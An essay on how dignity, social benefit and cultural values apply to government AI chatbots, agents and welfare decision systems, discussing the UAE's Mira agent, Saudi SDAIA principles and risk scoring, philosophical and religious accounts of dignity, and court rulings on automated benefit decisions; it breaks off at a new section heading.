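# Human dignity, societal benefit, and cultural and religious values in public-sector AI agents

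## Public-service AI and the principles written for it

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer questions from the public, fill in and file applications, and help decide who receives public benefits. Clerks once did all of this work on paper, and websites and phone apps later took over part of it. In the past few years, public bodies have begun to hand more of it to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many governments have also published principles for these systems. Common principles are that AI should respect human dignity (the worth every person has simply as a person), benefit society, and fit the culture, and in some states the religion, of the community it serves.

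Hardly anyone objects to these ideas in general terms. The difficulty comes when a civil servant or an engineer has to turn them into instructions for a particular system, and a lot then depends on what that system does.

### One applicant, three kinds of system

Salma, an invented applicant, is a widow with two children. Her identity card is about to expire, and she has just lost most of her income. In the chat window of a government website, she asks what she needs for a new card and whether there is any help for people in her position. The reply lists some documents and links to a page on income support. She is using a public-service chatbot, a conversational system through which a public body informs or guides people. The chatbot doesn't change any official record. If its answer is wrong, Salma may still find that out from the linked page or a neighbour, but she may also believe it and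 give up.

To renew the card itself, Salma uses a public-sector AI agent, an AI system that carries out steps of a public service for a person or an official as well as answering questions. She types her request, and the agent fetches her photograph and address from government records, fills in the form, takes the fee and submits the application. The United Arab Emirates' public portal describes such agents similarly, as AI that understands a request, works out the steps and uses available tools to carry out the task on someone's behalf (UAE Government, 2026). Mistakes are more awkward when the AI acts for her. If the agent uses an old address, it puts a false statement in an official file under Salma's name, and she may learn of it only when her card goes to the wrong house.

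A welfare decision system ranks, flags, approves or refuses people for public benefits, or advises an official who does. Suppose Salma, a widow, claims income support, and the system compares her declared income with tax data and marks her claim as suspicious because her late husband's salary is still on file. She gets a letter, but she never sees the software or has a conversation in which she could object.

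In practice, these types of system overlap. A single product can chat, file forms and pass data to a scoring system. If a chatbot tells a claimant that she does not qualify and she believes it, the chatbot has in effect decided her claim, even though no agency would list it as a decision system.

### The UAE's target, and Mira

In April 2026 the UAE cabinet announced a framework to move 50 per cent of government sectors, services and operations to "agentic" AI, which plans and carries out steps by itself, within two years. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the official announcement from Dubai Media Office, quotes the prime minister describing the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". He adds that the government will assess ministers and directors general on their ability to adopt the change, their speed, their understanding of the technology and their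 mastery of the tools. He does not mention accuracy or complaints among these criteria, though the announcement does promise a phased roll-out with continuous assessment of performance and impact.

It is also unclear what "half" refers to, because sectors, services and operations are different units. An agency that automates ten rarely used permits could report the same share as one that automates its ten most used.

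The first product is Mira, a "concierge agent" that ministers presented in Dubai on 23 November 2026. The state news agency WAM (2026) reported that the first services will open in March 2027. Users describe what they need in their own words, and Mira finds the right service and takes them through the transaction in the same conversation. Mira as announced is therefore an agent with a chatbot interface. The ministers demonstrated passport and identity card renewals, documents for newborns, residence permits for family members, work permits, university applications, school grades and bus tracking. A patient can describe symptoms in a video conversation, and Mira prepares a summary for the doctor. An investor can apply for an exemption from customs duty. None of the services demonstrated was a welfare benefit, so Salma's claim for income support would not be covered.

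That may not last. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE to launch AI assistant Mira for government services in March 2027* (2026), more than 1,000 federal officials are working on the wider project, and the government promises to have all its services, presumably including social support, on the platform before the end of 2027.

How much Mira will do without being asked is less clear. The chief of government services, Mohammed bin Taliah, told the launch audience that Mira holds people's data and official documents and, as Khaleej Times quoted him, "applies on their behalf proactively". In WAM's account, users can review their details and confirm requests, "depending on the service". The passport may be the same whether an agent files after the holder presses a button or because a date in a database is approaching, but the holder's position is quite different if something on the form is false.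 According to the UAE Government page, agents may take only permitted actions and people will have human support when they need it, so there are some limits on what an agent may do alone.

### What the Saudi principles require

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), which regulates data and AI in the kingdom, published *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("Principles of AI Ethics") in 2023. The document covers public bodies, companies, non-profit organisations and individuals who develop or adopt AI. Its seven headings are fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefits, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability.

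The "Humanity" principle requires builders to follow a fair and ethical method based on human rights and fundamental cultural values, for the good and flourishing of humankind. Systems must not deceive or manipulate people, and they should strengthen human skills and leave people room to make their own choices. The word "dignity" does not appear in the principle, though much of what it forbids would violate dignity on most accounts.

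SDAIA then sets out instructions for each stage of a system's life. At the planning stage, designers work out how the system will comply with fundamental human rights and the kingdom's cultural and social values, and how they will test this. When they build it, they must make sure that automated decisions take those rights and values into account. After launch, they assess the results periodically, and whoever operates the system must correct anything harmful. Nearly every one of these instructions mentions rights and cultural values together. SDAIA ranks neither above the other, so a team that finds a conflict between them has to resolve it itself.

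"Social and Environmental Benefits" is structured the same way. AI should serve social and environmental priorities that benefit individuals and society, and it should not cause or speed up harm. After launch, the operator must keep assessing the system's social, cultural, economic and environmental effects against the priority goals the team set during planning. Under fairness, SDAIA also asks agencies to measure the general harm a system does and the benefit it achieves. SDAIA does not specify a unit for either, or a rule for a system that helps most people and hurts a few.

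The most useful guidance for Salma's case appears under other headings. The transparency principle gives people affected by a system access to the rationale for its decisions, in a form they can understand, and calls for a mechanism to record and resolve complaints. The accountability principle calls for a system's designers, developers and implementers to be named, and for stakeholders to be able to reach them. Under the reliability principle, a human must oversee any system whose decisions concern the preservation of life or have irreversible effects.

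Each of these needs interpreting before anyone can apply it. For example, it is unclear whether three months without income support is an effect that nobody can undo. The agency can pay the arrears later, but by then Salma may have lost her flat. The text is also not always consistent. The humanity principle rules out all deception, but under the accountability principle, systems should not deceive people or harm their freedom of choice "without justification". That qualifier may apply only to freedom of choice, but a vendor's lawyer could read it as covering deception too.

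SDAIA's *أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2024), a guide to AI ethics for executives, is closer to daily practice. It advises organisations to tell users when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, explain how much AI contributed to a decision, use non-technical language, and let users question the system's output.

None of this is enforceable law in the ordinary sense. SDAIA does require conformity assessments for systems that pose a high risk to fundamental rights, and it bars some uses, including social scoring. But it measures compliance with the principles through voluntary registration and encourages it with badges. The law firm CMS notes in *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* that Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law. The UAE Government's counterpart, *AI Ethics Principles & Guidelines* (2022), is similarly general, with a promise to give AI systems human values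 and make them beneficial to society.

### UNESCO and the Council of Europe

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adopted on 23 November 2021, is one of two international texts that cover the same ground. According to SDAIA's executive guide, 193 countries have adopted it, including Saudi Arabia. As a recommendation, it creates no treaty obligations. The whole document is founded on human dignity, meaning each person's intrinsic and equal worth, and it adds that nobody should treat people as objects. It also calls for respect for cultural diversity, but on terms consistent with human rights law, which gives rights a priority that the Saudi wording leaves open. People should be able to obtain the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision.

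The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. Article 7 requires them to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life of an AI system. Under other articles, where a system significantly affects human rights, people must have enough information to contest its decisions and an effective way to complain to the authorities. The convention leaves the choice of measures to each state and does not specify what a letter like Salma's should say.

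### From "humanity" to something a tester can check

In a 2013 essay, *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, the Dutch philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel proposed a way to fill in the missing steps. His value hierarchy has three layers. The top layer is a value, such as animal welfare in his example of housing for laying hens. The middle layer consists of norms that serve the value, such as giving hens enough living space. The bottom layer consists of requirements precise enough to design for, such as a minimum floor area for each hen. Each layer exists for the sake of the one above it, so one can ask of any requirement what it is for. Each layer also makes the one above more specific by adding new content, so nobody can deduce the minimum floor area from the idea of welfare.

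For public services the bottom layer consists of behavioural requirements, statements of what a system must or must not do, precise enough for someone to test. Here is one chain:

1. Value: humanity, in SDAIA's sense.
2. Norm: a person about whom the state decides can understand the decision and challenge it.
3. Behavioural requirement: a refusal states its reason and how to reach an official.

A reasonable person could have reached a different conclusion at each step of this reasoning, though it looks almost automatic and SDAIA's text supports every step. The text covers people's freedom to decide, access to the rationale, and staff they can reach.

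People can derive different norms from the value of humanity. One reader might take it to mean that nobody should learn of a refusal from a machine, so an official would have to telephone Salma even if an automated letter explained the decision well. Another might want above all to spare people shame. Because the reasons for a refusal can include a debt, a divorce or a criminal record, and families share phones, this reader would keep the message short and give no details until the applicant asks for them. These norms all serve humanity, but an agency with limited staff cannot follow all of them fully, and the principle does not establish which to prefer.

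If the agency settles on understanding and challenge as the purposes of giving reasons, it must still decide what counts as a reason. Salma's letter could state only that she does not meet the conditions, or that her household income is above the limit. It could also give the income on file, the limit, and the source of each amount, including a monthly salary in her husband's name. All three versions "state a reason", and only the last lets her see what went wrong. But that version may reveal information about other members of the household, and where the system looks for fraud, a precise account of what raised suspicion can also help people who commit fraud learn what to hide.

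The term "an official" is no clearer, because it covers both a call-centre worker who can only read the refusal aloud and a caseworker with the power to reverse it. UNESCO settles this point by asking for someone who can review and correct the decision. SDAIA's rule on reachable people covers those who design, develop and implement the system, but reaching an engineer would be of little use to Salma.

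The last step is the test itself, in which a tester might draw 200 refusals at random, check each for a reason and ring the number it gives. The agency has to decide what share must pass. If it sets the bar at 95 per cent, it can leave ten of those 200 people without an explanation and still report success. It also has to decide whether a lawyer should judge if a reason is understandable, or someone with Salma's schooling, reading in her first language. Formal refusals are easy to find in a database and sample. But no refusal is recorded when an agent doesn't submit an application because one document is missing, and none was recorded when Salma read in a chat that she would probably not qualify. A system could therefore pass the test perfectly even if most of the people it turns away could not appear in the sample.

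People who fully agree about humanity can still disagree on each of these points, and drafting the principle more carefully would not change that. Van de Poel thought the merit of his scheme was that it lets others see and dispute such judgements, though he did not claim that it removes them. At present, many of them end up in procurement documents or a developer's instructions to a language model, which Salma does not see.

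### Likelihood times impact

More recently, SDAIA responded to the gap between principle and practice with a scoring procedure, the National Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework. The law firm Gowling WLG, which has published a detailed summary, dates it to April 2026, while LexisNexis' *Saudi Arabia National AI Risk Management Framework Launched* (2026) gives 14 July as the announcement date. An earlier version may explain the difference, since a United States government notice, the International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT*, describes a draft.

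According to Gowling WLG, the framework rests on Islamic values, including human dignity, justice, transparency, the protection of rights and doing no harm, and the seven principles of 2023 build on these values. SDAIA intends the framework as a governance tool, and it contains no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. Agencies can use it to work out whether they have a problem, but it does not specify what a refusal should contain.

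The procedure runs from a description of the system and its users through the identification, scoring and treatment of risks to monitoring after launch. For the score, the agency rates how likely a harm is within a year and how bad it would be, each on four levels, and multiplies the two. The result lies between 1 and 16:

| Likelihood in a year | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
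|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, under 1% (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium | 4, medium |
| Unlikely, 1–10% (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, high |
| Likely, 10–50% (3) | 3, medium | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, high |
| Near-certain, 50% or more (4) | 4, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 16, catastrophic |

This is useful because an agency must write down its worries, give each safeguard an owner and a deadline, and formally decide whether to approve, limit or stop the system. It also lets managers and regulators compare projects. The arithmetic is probably good enough for a server failure or a data leak.

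Multiplying likelihood by impact works less well for dignity. A near-certain harm of low impact scores 4, and so does a rare harm of catastrophic impact, a level that SDAIA reserves for cases such as threats to public safety or the loss of basic rights. Frequent minor annoyances can therefore score the same as a small chance that someone loses a basic right. The score also omits uncertainty about how a model will behave, which SDAIA includes in its definition of AI risk alongside likelihood and severity.

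The risk score also depends heavily on how the agency words the risk. If a welfare decision system handles 100,000 claims a year and refuses one in a thousand for no good reason, it makes about 100 baseless refusals a year. If the agency describes the risk as "the system wrongly refuses somebody", it is near-certain and, with high impact, scores 12. If the agency writes "the system wrongly refuses a given applicant", the likelihood is 0.1 per cent and the same failure scores 3. The agency can defend either wording. SDAIA asks it to consider how many people a harm affects when it rates the impact, which would narrow the gap between the scores if the agency does so consistently.

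A smaller problem is that humiliating or dismissive treatment is not one of the seven risk categories in Gowling WLG's account, which range from bias and privacy to misinformation, misuse and the ways people interact with machines. An assessor could file it under "bias, discrimination and harm" or under interaction, or could overlook it. (The Saudi newspaper Okaz lists the seven differently, with headings closer to the principles themselves, so the exact names are somewhat uncertain.) After scoring, the agency chooses whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, transfer part of it through contracts or insurance, or accept it. When it accepts the risk of a wrongful refusal, Salma lives with the consequences, although nobody asked her.

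SDAIA includes one worked case, in an appendix. A government agency uses a large language model to help its staff prepare internal reports: periodic updates, memos, meeting summaries and first drafts. A person reviews every output before anyone uses it. The model runs on internal or approved infrastructure and receives no sensitive or classified information. The agency finds eight risks, takes them through the whole procedure and rates them all medium. Gowling WLG reasonably takes this as a sign of how much a careful process turns up in an apparently harmless writing tool, though medium also covers seven of the sixteen squares in the table, more than any other band.

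The case shows how to fill in the forms, but it leaves open nearly everything about dealings with the public because its assumptions exclude the public. The staff member who uses the model can spot and fix a bad summary, whereas Salma often cannot know that an answer about her entitlements is wrong. Reviewing every memo is feasible, but reviewing every reply from a national assistant before the user reads it would defeat the purpose of having one. An agent that holds passports and birth records could not comply with the ban on sensitive information. The model in the appendix never refuses anyone anything, so the case offers no precedent for the rating an agency would need first in a benefits system, which is the impact score of a refusal made without giving a reason.

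## What human dignity means

To score the impact of an unexplained refusal, an agency needs to know what such a refusal does to a person apart from costing her money. If Salma later gets her income support with arrears, little financial loss would remain. Most people would still think that the agency had wronged her, and "dignity" is the usual word for what it failed to respect. Philosophers, theologians and judges have explained the word in several ways, not all of which lead to the same instructions for a computer system.

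### Worth and rank

The most quoted account comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He imagines a "realm of ends", an ideal community of rational beings under laws that each of them could have made for all, where "everything has either a price or a dignity". A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, while whatever has dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Skill and hard work have a market price, and wit has what Kant calls an affective price, because people enjoy it. Kant thinks that only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. This dignity rests on autonomy, which for Kant is a rational being's ability to give itself the moral law it obeys.

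It follows that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. An agency uses Salma as a means when it studies her old file to improve its forms, but Kant need not object as long as it also decides her claim properly. The agency would treat people merely as means if it stopped the payments of a few honest claimants, picked at random, to frighten the rest into honesty. Even if this reduced fraud by far more than those claimants lost, the savings would not justify it on Kant's view. Compensating the claimants would not make it acceptable to have used them in this way either.

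Jeremy Waldron argues in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2009) that lawyers have relied too heavily on this definition. Kant's word, *Würde*, is closer to "worth" than to the English "dignity", and worth and dignity call for different responses. People protect or treasure a thing of worth, whereas they respect and defer to a person of rank.

Dignity used to belong to rank. When Richard II gave up the English crown in 1399, the statute recorded that he gave up its "Dignite" as well. Nobles, bishops and holders of doctorates had dignities of their own. English law also protected lords from insult. In 1606 the Earl of Lincoln sued a man who had called him "a base earl", and two of the judges thought an earl could win a suit over general abuse, though a commoner could not. Waldron proposes that modern societies kept the high rank and gave it to everybody. He borrows the philosopher Gregory Vlastos's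 image of a caste society with a single, very high caste.

Waldron finds this rank in ordinary legal procedure. Legal systems mostly leave people to apply the rules to their own conduct, and trust them with loose standards such as "reasonable care". In a dispute, the parties get a hearing before a tribunal, which must respond to their arguments when it gives its reasons. He writes that applying a norm to a human being is unlike deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because it "involves paying attention to a point of view".

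An agency that thought only about Salma's worth could make sure she never went hungry without asking her anything. If it thought about her rank, it would have to hear her account of her late husband's salary, however little money was at stake.

Scholars disagree about how far apart Kant and Waldron are. Ralf Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, reads Kant himself as giving humanity a status, and finds talk of its "value" somewhat misleading. Waldron concedes that Kant's later writings connect dignity with rank. He also says he would have to reconsider if the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is right that Kant extended to everyone the old ethic of honour, in which a man of honour would not sell his independence at any price. This disagreement probably doesn't matter to a civil servant, since a refusal without reasons looks bad on either reading.

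### The image of God and the children of Adam

In the Christian account, dignity comes from God, who according to the Book of Genesis made human beings in his own image. Because states do not confer it, they cannot withdraw it. In *Evangelium Vitae*, a 1995 encyclical (a formal papal letter) that Waldron quotes at length, John Paul II wrote that a reflection of God shines in every person. He also criticized equating dignity with the ability to communicate in words, which he thought left no place for the unborn or the dying. The Second Vatican Council had earlier listed offences against the person that extend beyond bioethics, including subhuman living conditions and work that treats people only as tools for profit.

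Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical "on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", extends this line of teaching to AI. The pope signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, on the condition of industrial workers. The date suggests that he sees AI as a social question comparable to factory labour. The subtitle identifies the person as what needs protection, which is a different starting point from asking how safe or reliable a system is.

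John Paul II's point about words is awkward for public services that work through conversation, because a man with dementia who cannot explain what he needs has the same claim to respect as a fluent typist. Waldron's account is harder to apply to him because it places a high value on standing up and speaking for oneself. Waldron's answer borrows from John Locke, who said that children are not born in a state of full equality but are born *to* it, like the heirs to a title. That works well for infants but less well for adults who will never be able to take up the title, or who have permanently lost the ability to do so.

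In Islamic thought the corresponding term is karama, the dignity or honour that God gives to human beings. The central text is verse 17:70 of the Qur'an, in which God says he has honoured the children of Adam, carried them over land and sea, provided them with good things and favoured them above many of his creatures. The Arabic verb for "honoured" shares its root with karama. Modern interpreters have emphasised that the verse refers to Adam's descendants without mentioning belief. Mohammad Hashim Kamali, a scholar of Islamic law, argues in *The Dignity of Man* that God bestows this honour on everyone as a favour, so nobody has to earn it by good conduct.

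Verse 49:13, however, describes the most God-fearing people as the most honoured in God's sight, with a word from the same root. One way to reconcile the two verses is to distinguish a basic dignity, equal for all, from a further honour that people gain through piety. The Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam, which the Organisation of the Islamic Conference adopted in 1990, makes roughly this distinction. Under the Declaration, everyone is equal in basic dignity and obligations, and true faith enhances that dignity. Only the equal dignity can matter to a welfare agency, because the agency cannot know a claimant's standing before God.

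Muslim jurists have also disagreed about who has legal inviolability and why. The Turkish sociologist Recep Şentürk describes two views. He traces the first, that people have it simply because they are human, to Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century founder of the Hanafi school of law. He associates the second, that it comes from faith or a treaty of protection, with al-Shafi'i. Both views could protect a non-Muslim resident, but only Abu Hanifa's would protect her for the same reason as her Muslim neighbour. If an agency in a Muslim-majority state bases its rules on karama, Kamali's reading gives it good reason to extend them to foreign residents.

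### The object formula and the hijacked plane

German judges have had to apply dignity as a legal rule because the first article of the constitution, the Basic Law, declares it inviolable. Their test is the object formula, under which the state violates dignity when it treats a person as a mere object of its action. The best-known application is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, on a provision of the Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft, even with passengers on board, if someone was about to use it as a weapon against people's lives.

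The court started from the premise that every person has dignity, whatever their characteristics, condition, achievements or social status. The state therefore may not treat anyone in a way that calls into question their status as a conscious subject or in law. The judges added that whether it has done so depends on the individual case.

They then turned to the passengers and crew, who have no influence on events and cannot escape. If the state shoots, it kills them as a means to save others and decides on its own whether they live. The court rejected each of the arguments put to it in defence of this:

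- That people who board a plane consent to the risk was "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- That the passengers are doomed anyway makes no difference, because a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be. Nor could anyone on the ground usually be sure that they are doomed.
- To regard the passengers as part of the weapon is to think of them as part of a thing.
- The state does have a duty to protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

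The court left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives to save the state itself, since the Act dealt with lesser emergencies.

The court reached the opposite conclusion for a plane carrying only the attackers. Shooting it down would not treat them as objects, because the state would be holding them to the consequences of their own free decisions, and they could avert the shot at any time by turning away. (The court still struck down the whole provision because the federal parliament had no power to enact it.) The same missile could kill an attacker and a passenger, but only killing the passenger would violate dignity. In applying the formula, the court therefore looked at whether the state's action responded to something the person had chosen and could still change, not at how severe the harm was.

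Waldron calls the judgment admirable and brave, and possibly right, though he thinks it leaves behind much of what people ordinarily associate with dignity. Killing someone is also very different from stopping their benefits, but the court's reasoning may be relevant to fraud detection. An agency that stops a payment because the claimant lied about her income is holding her responsible for what she did. If it stops the payment because people with her age, address and family size often lie, she did nothing to cause the decision and can do nothing to prevent it.

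### Can a person lose it, and does it carry duties?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has complained that writers on dignity contradict themselves when they say both that slavery takes it away and that nothing can. The German court avoids this contradiction by separating dignity, which nobody can take away, from the claim to respect that follows from it, which others can violate. Waldron draws a similar distinction with the example of a free man enslaved by mistake. The man is still legally free while he is in chains, and his legal freedom is the reason someone ought to remove them.

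If dignity is a kind of rank, it is harder to explain why no one can lose it, because kings could strip a noble of his title. In the later *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant writes that everyone in a state has at least the dignity of a citizen, except someone who has lost it by his own crime. Vlastos thought modern law had removed this exception, since no court can sentence even a criminal to second-class citizenship. On the German, Catholic and Vlastos's accounts, and on Kamali's reading of karama, a proven fraudster still has her dignity, so an agency may reclaim the money and prosecute her but may not humiliate her.

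Several of these traditions attach duties to dignity. A Roman of rank had to behave with decorum. Kant, in a passage Waldron calls priggish, tells his readers to be no man's lackey, to avoid debts they cannot fully secure and to accept no favours they could do without. Someone applying for income support might find this hard to read. I think most of these writers would answer that income support is a right, so Kant's warning about favours does not apply to it.

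Joel Feinberg, whom Waldron quotes, described a right as something that people can insist on "without embarrassment or shame". If Salma has a right to support, she is not asking for a favour when she claims it. Officials would also misuse these duties if they made decent treatment depend on decent behaviour. Kant's duties are addressed to the person whose dignity is in question, and they do not permit an agency to be rude to a claimant who shouts.

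### Autonomy, privacy, fairness and courtesy

Designers often already have rules for consent, data protection, bias and tone, and may reasonably wonder what considering dignity adds. A few cases help distinguish dignity from these other concerns.

In a French case of 1995, dignity conflicted with autonomy, in the everyday sense of making one's own choices. A mayor had banned an event at which nightclub customers threw a man with dwarfism, Manuel Wackenheim, onto a mattress. Wackenheim had agreed to it and earned his living that way, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the ban on grounds of dignity. He replied that dignity consisted in having a job, and many people sympathise with him. A public service could raise the same problem by offering claimants a small bonus to appear, with name and photograph, on a page of grateful recipients. The offer would be degrading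 even if every claimant who accepted it did so freely.

Privacy is easier to distinguish from dignity. An agency can keep Salma's data completely private and still demean her by sending a letter that calls her a burden on the taxpayer. It can also clearly intrude on her privacy by going through her bank statements, but treat her with respect by explaining why it needs them and asking her about anything odd.

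Dignity overlaps more with fairness, since some unfairness violates dignity. South Africa's Constitutional Court, as Waldron reports, held that discrimination assaults dignity because it is based on the assumption that one group is inferior to others. Still, a system that refuses people of every origin and income at the same rate, and never tells any of them why, treats them equally but badly. A rounding error that gives a neighbour slightly more than Salma is unfair without insulting anyone.

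Courtesy is probably the easiest thing to mistake for dignity, because politeness is easy to build into software. A chatbot may use Salma's name and offer condolences, yet have no way to record that the salary on file belonged to a dead man. A brusque clerk shows her more respect by reading her papers, finding the error and correcting it.

### Is the word any use?

In a 2003 *British Medical Journal* editorial titled "Dignity Is a Useless Concept", the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either restatements of older principles or slogans. When they mean anything, she argued, they mean respect for persons, which requires doctors to obtain informed consent, keep confidences, and avoid discrimination and abuse. On this view, an agency that already has good rules on each of these gains nothing by adding a rule about dignity.

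Waldron replies that Macklin and Pinker oppose the word because they dislike the Catholic positions on abortion and embryo research that people defend with it. That may be true, but Macklin's argument could be sound whatever her motives. The cases above are a better answer to it, at least in part. The grateful recipients consent, and nobody breaches their confidence or discriminates against them. Macklin could say that the scheme is abusive and so fails to respect persons. But then "respect for persons" would cover everything that others call dignity, and the disagreement would be about which term to use.

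Her objection is still useful when writing requirements. If a team can leave out the word "dignity" without losing anything, it should. For example, a rule that a refusal letter must name the source of each income figure doesn't need the word.

Using the word "dignity" in law can also do harm. Canada's Supreme Court made dignity central to its discrimination law in 1999, but gave this up in 2008 because it found the concept abstract, subjective and hard to apply. The requirement had also burdened people bringing equality claims, who had to show an injury to their dignity as well as unequal treatment. A complaints form that required Salma to explain how a wrong refusal had injured her dignity would repeat the mistake. She should only have to show that the refusal was wrong, or that nobody explained it.

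*Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* (2008), by the legal scholar Christopher McCrudden, surveys how courts in many countries use the idea. McCrudden found a minimal core with three elements: every human being has intrinsic worth, others must recognise and respect that worth, and the state exists for the sake of the individual, not the reverse. Beyond this core, judges use the same word for different local conceptions. Waldron's examples fit this finding, since many countries ban hate speech partly to protect people's dignity, while lawyers in the United States tend to discuss such bans as a conflict between dignity and freedom.

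The core is enough for a designer to infer a short list of prohibitions: a system must not insult people, refuse valid claims to meet a savings target, or leave people without any way to contest what the state has done to them. Few people from any of the traditions above would dispute these prohibitions, which would have ruled out some bad ideas.

It gives a designer little further guidance and, like SDAIA's humanity principle, does not settle how to word or deliver Salma's refusal. Someone who starts from worth will care most that she isn't left destitute, a concern related to the right to a minimum subsistence that German judges have derived from dignity. Someone who starts from rank will put the hearing first. Whichever an agency funds first, it should record that as its own choice rather than attribute it to dignity itself.

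### The argument against fully automated decisions

The core also leaves open whether a state may let software decide about a person with no official involved. Many people feel that it may not, and data-protection law in Europe restricts such decisions. The argument from dignity combines Waldron's view of hearings with the object formula:

1. When the state applies a rule to a person, it owes her consideration of her own account of the facts and of how the rule fits them.
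2. Considering an account means understanding it and being able to change the outcome because of it.
3. A fully automated system cannot do this.
4. A state that decides about a person without considering her account treats her as an object, and so violates her dignity.

If all four are true, every fully automated decision about a person violates dignity, which is too broad a conclusion. Waldron ties hearings to cases where people cannot apply the rule to themselves or where there is a dispute, and when software renews Salma's identity card as she asked, there is nothing to dispute. The duty to consider her account matters mainly when the state refuses a request, reduces a benefit or imposes a penalty. Even then, a review after the first decision could meet the duty, if it comes before she loses her flat.

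Officials also apply rules mechanically, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who objects to machines in particular. A clerk with three minutes per file and no authority to depart from the manual considers Salma's account no more than a program does. A clerk might sometimes notice the husband's death certificate and tell a supervisor, which is a real advantage. But where the agency has forbidden this or left no time for it, the clerk's decision is as wrong as the program's under the fourth premise. The duty to listen therefore survives the objection, but a human signature is not enough to fulfil it, and having an official approve 200 automated refusals an hour does very little for applicants' dignity.

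The claim that software cannot consider an account has also become harder to defend. Older systems accepted only the fields on a form, but a language model can read Salma's explanation in her own words, compare it with the register of deaths and, if the agency allows it, reverse the refusal. People dispute whether it *understands* her. If understanding means responding correctly to what she says, testers can measure how often a system does so, and the third premise may be false for some systems. Another view is that consideration must come from a person. Stephen Darwall, whose reading of Kant Waldron discusses, locates dignity in the demands that people make on one another and the respect they can require in return. On that view a machine cannot replace the official, however well it reads, because it isn't a party to the relationship. I know of no neutral way to choose between these views.

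A second objection is that a machine may be more accurate and consistent than officials. Suppose that officials wrongly refuse 300 of every 10,000 valid claims and a program wrongly refuses 100. It would be strange to tell the 200 people who now get their money that the agency has sacrificed their dignity. Defenders of the argument might cite the hijacked plane, where saving lives on the ground could not justify killing the passengers. But the state would have killed the passengers as a means of saving others, whereas the agency does not use the people wrongly refused by the program as a means of helping the 200.

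The program's advantage is smaller if its errors are concentrated in one group. The clerks' 300 errors may have been scattered at random among their files because they were tired, while the program's 100 nearly all affect widows with a dead husband's salary on record. Because the program is consistent, it would then make the same mistake for everyone in Salma's position. In any case, accuracy affects how many people need a hearing, but not what the state owes them. An agency can use the more accurate program for first decisions and have officials hear the people who contest them.

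Finally, some people would rather not have an official judge them. Salma may not want to describe her debts to a clerk who lives on her street, or she may expect him to be prejudiced. Waldron's own view supports her, since he stresses that people with rights control the pursuit of their own grievances, and a person who may demand a hearing may presumably decline one. The German court's rejection of consent doesn't rule this out, because the court dismissed a consent that nobody had actually given. So the first premise should change slightly, to say that the state owes Salma the opportunity to have her account considered, and that she decides whether to take it.

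With these changes, the argument supports only the claim that the state violates a person's dignity when it decides against her and gives her no timely way to put her case to someone who can understand it and change the result. It no longer supports a ban on automated decisions. Those who side with Darwall will insist that the person hearing her case be human, and an agency has practical reasons to agree until there is good evidence about how well software handles unusual cases. Her choice between the program and the official must also be real. If the program answers in nine minutes and the official in nine weeks, a widow with no income will choose the program, and the agency cannot treat that as proof that she preferred it.

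## Dignity in decisions about benefits and livelihood

Judges and official inquiries in several countries have examined what happened when governments left benefit decisions to software or rigid formulas. Their findings support requiring a welfare decision system to leave people enough to live on, consider each case individually, avoid presuming guilt, give reasons, and give people an effective way to challenge decisions.

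Of these rulings, only the German ones rest on dignity itself. Australian judges applied social security law, a Dutch court applied the right to privacy, and the courts in Arkansas asked whether the state had announced its new method properly. The link to dignity is therefore partly an interpretation, but a reasonable one, because a guaranteed minimum protects a person's worth and the other four requirements stop the state from deciding about her as if she had nothing to say.

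### Enough to live on

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010*, derived a right to a subsistence minimum from the constitution's dignity article together with its principle of the social welfare state. Everyone in need must have the means for physical existence and for a minimum of participation in social, cultural and political life. Covering food and rent is therefore presumably not enough if someone can't afford a phone or the bus to see her relatives. The case concerned Hartz IV, a basic benefit that about 6.7 million people received, according to the human rights network ESCR-Net's *Hartz IV GFCC, Judgment of the First Senate of 09 February 2010*.

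The judges found the rules for the standard rates unconstitutional and gave the legislature until the end of 2010 to write new ones, but did not set an amount. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 18 July 2012* called cash benefits for asylum seekers "evidently insufficient" because the amount had not changed since 1993. It described the minimum as a human right, so it does not depend on German citizenship. But in 2014 the judges accepted the revised Hartz IV rates and, as ESCR-Net reports, said that courts should intervene only where the legislature's approach is clearly defective. Claimants can therefore insist on a minimum but will rarely persuade a court to raise it.

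In 2019 the court also struck down benefit cuts of 60 and 100 per cent for jobseekers who failed to cooperate, though it allowed cuts of 30 per cent with exceptions for hardship. People keep their dignity even when they behave badly, so they also keep their claim to the minimum.

For software, this means that no automatic deduction or suspension may take a household below the minimum. The software has to check each payment period separately. If an agency suspends Salma's income support in March and pays all of it in June, her income for the year will look adequate even though she had no money for food in April.

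### Averages and the individual case

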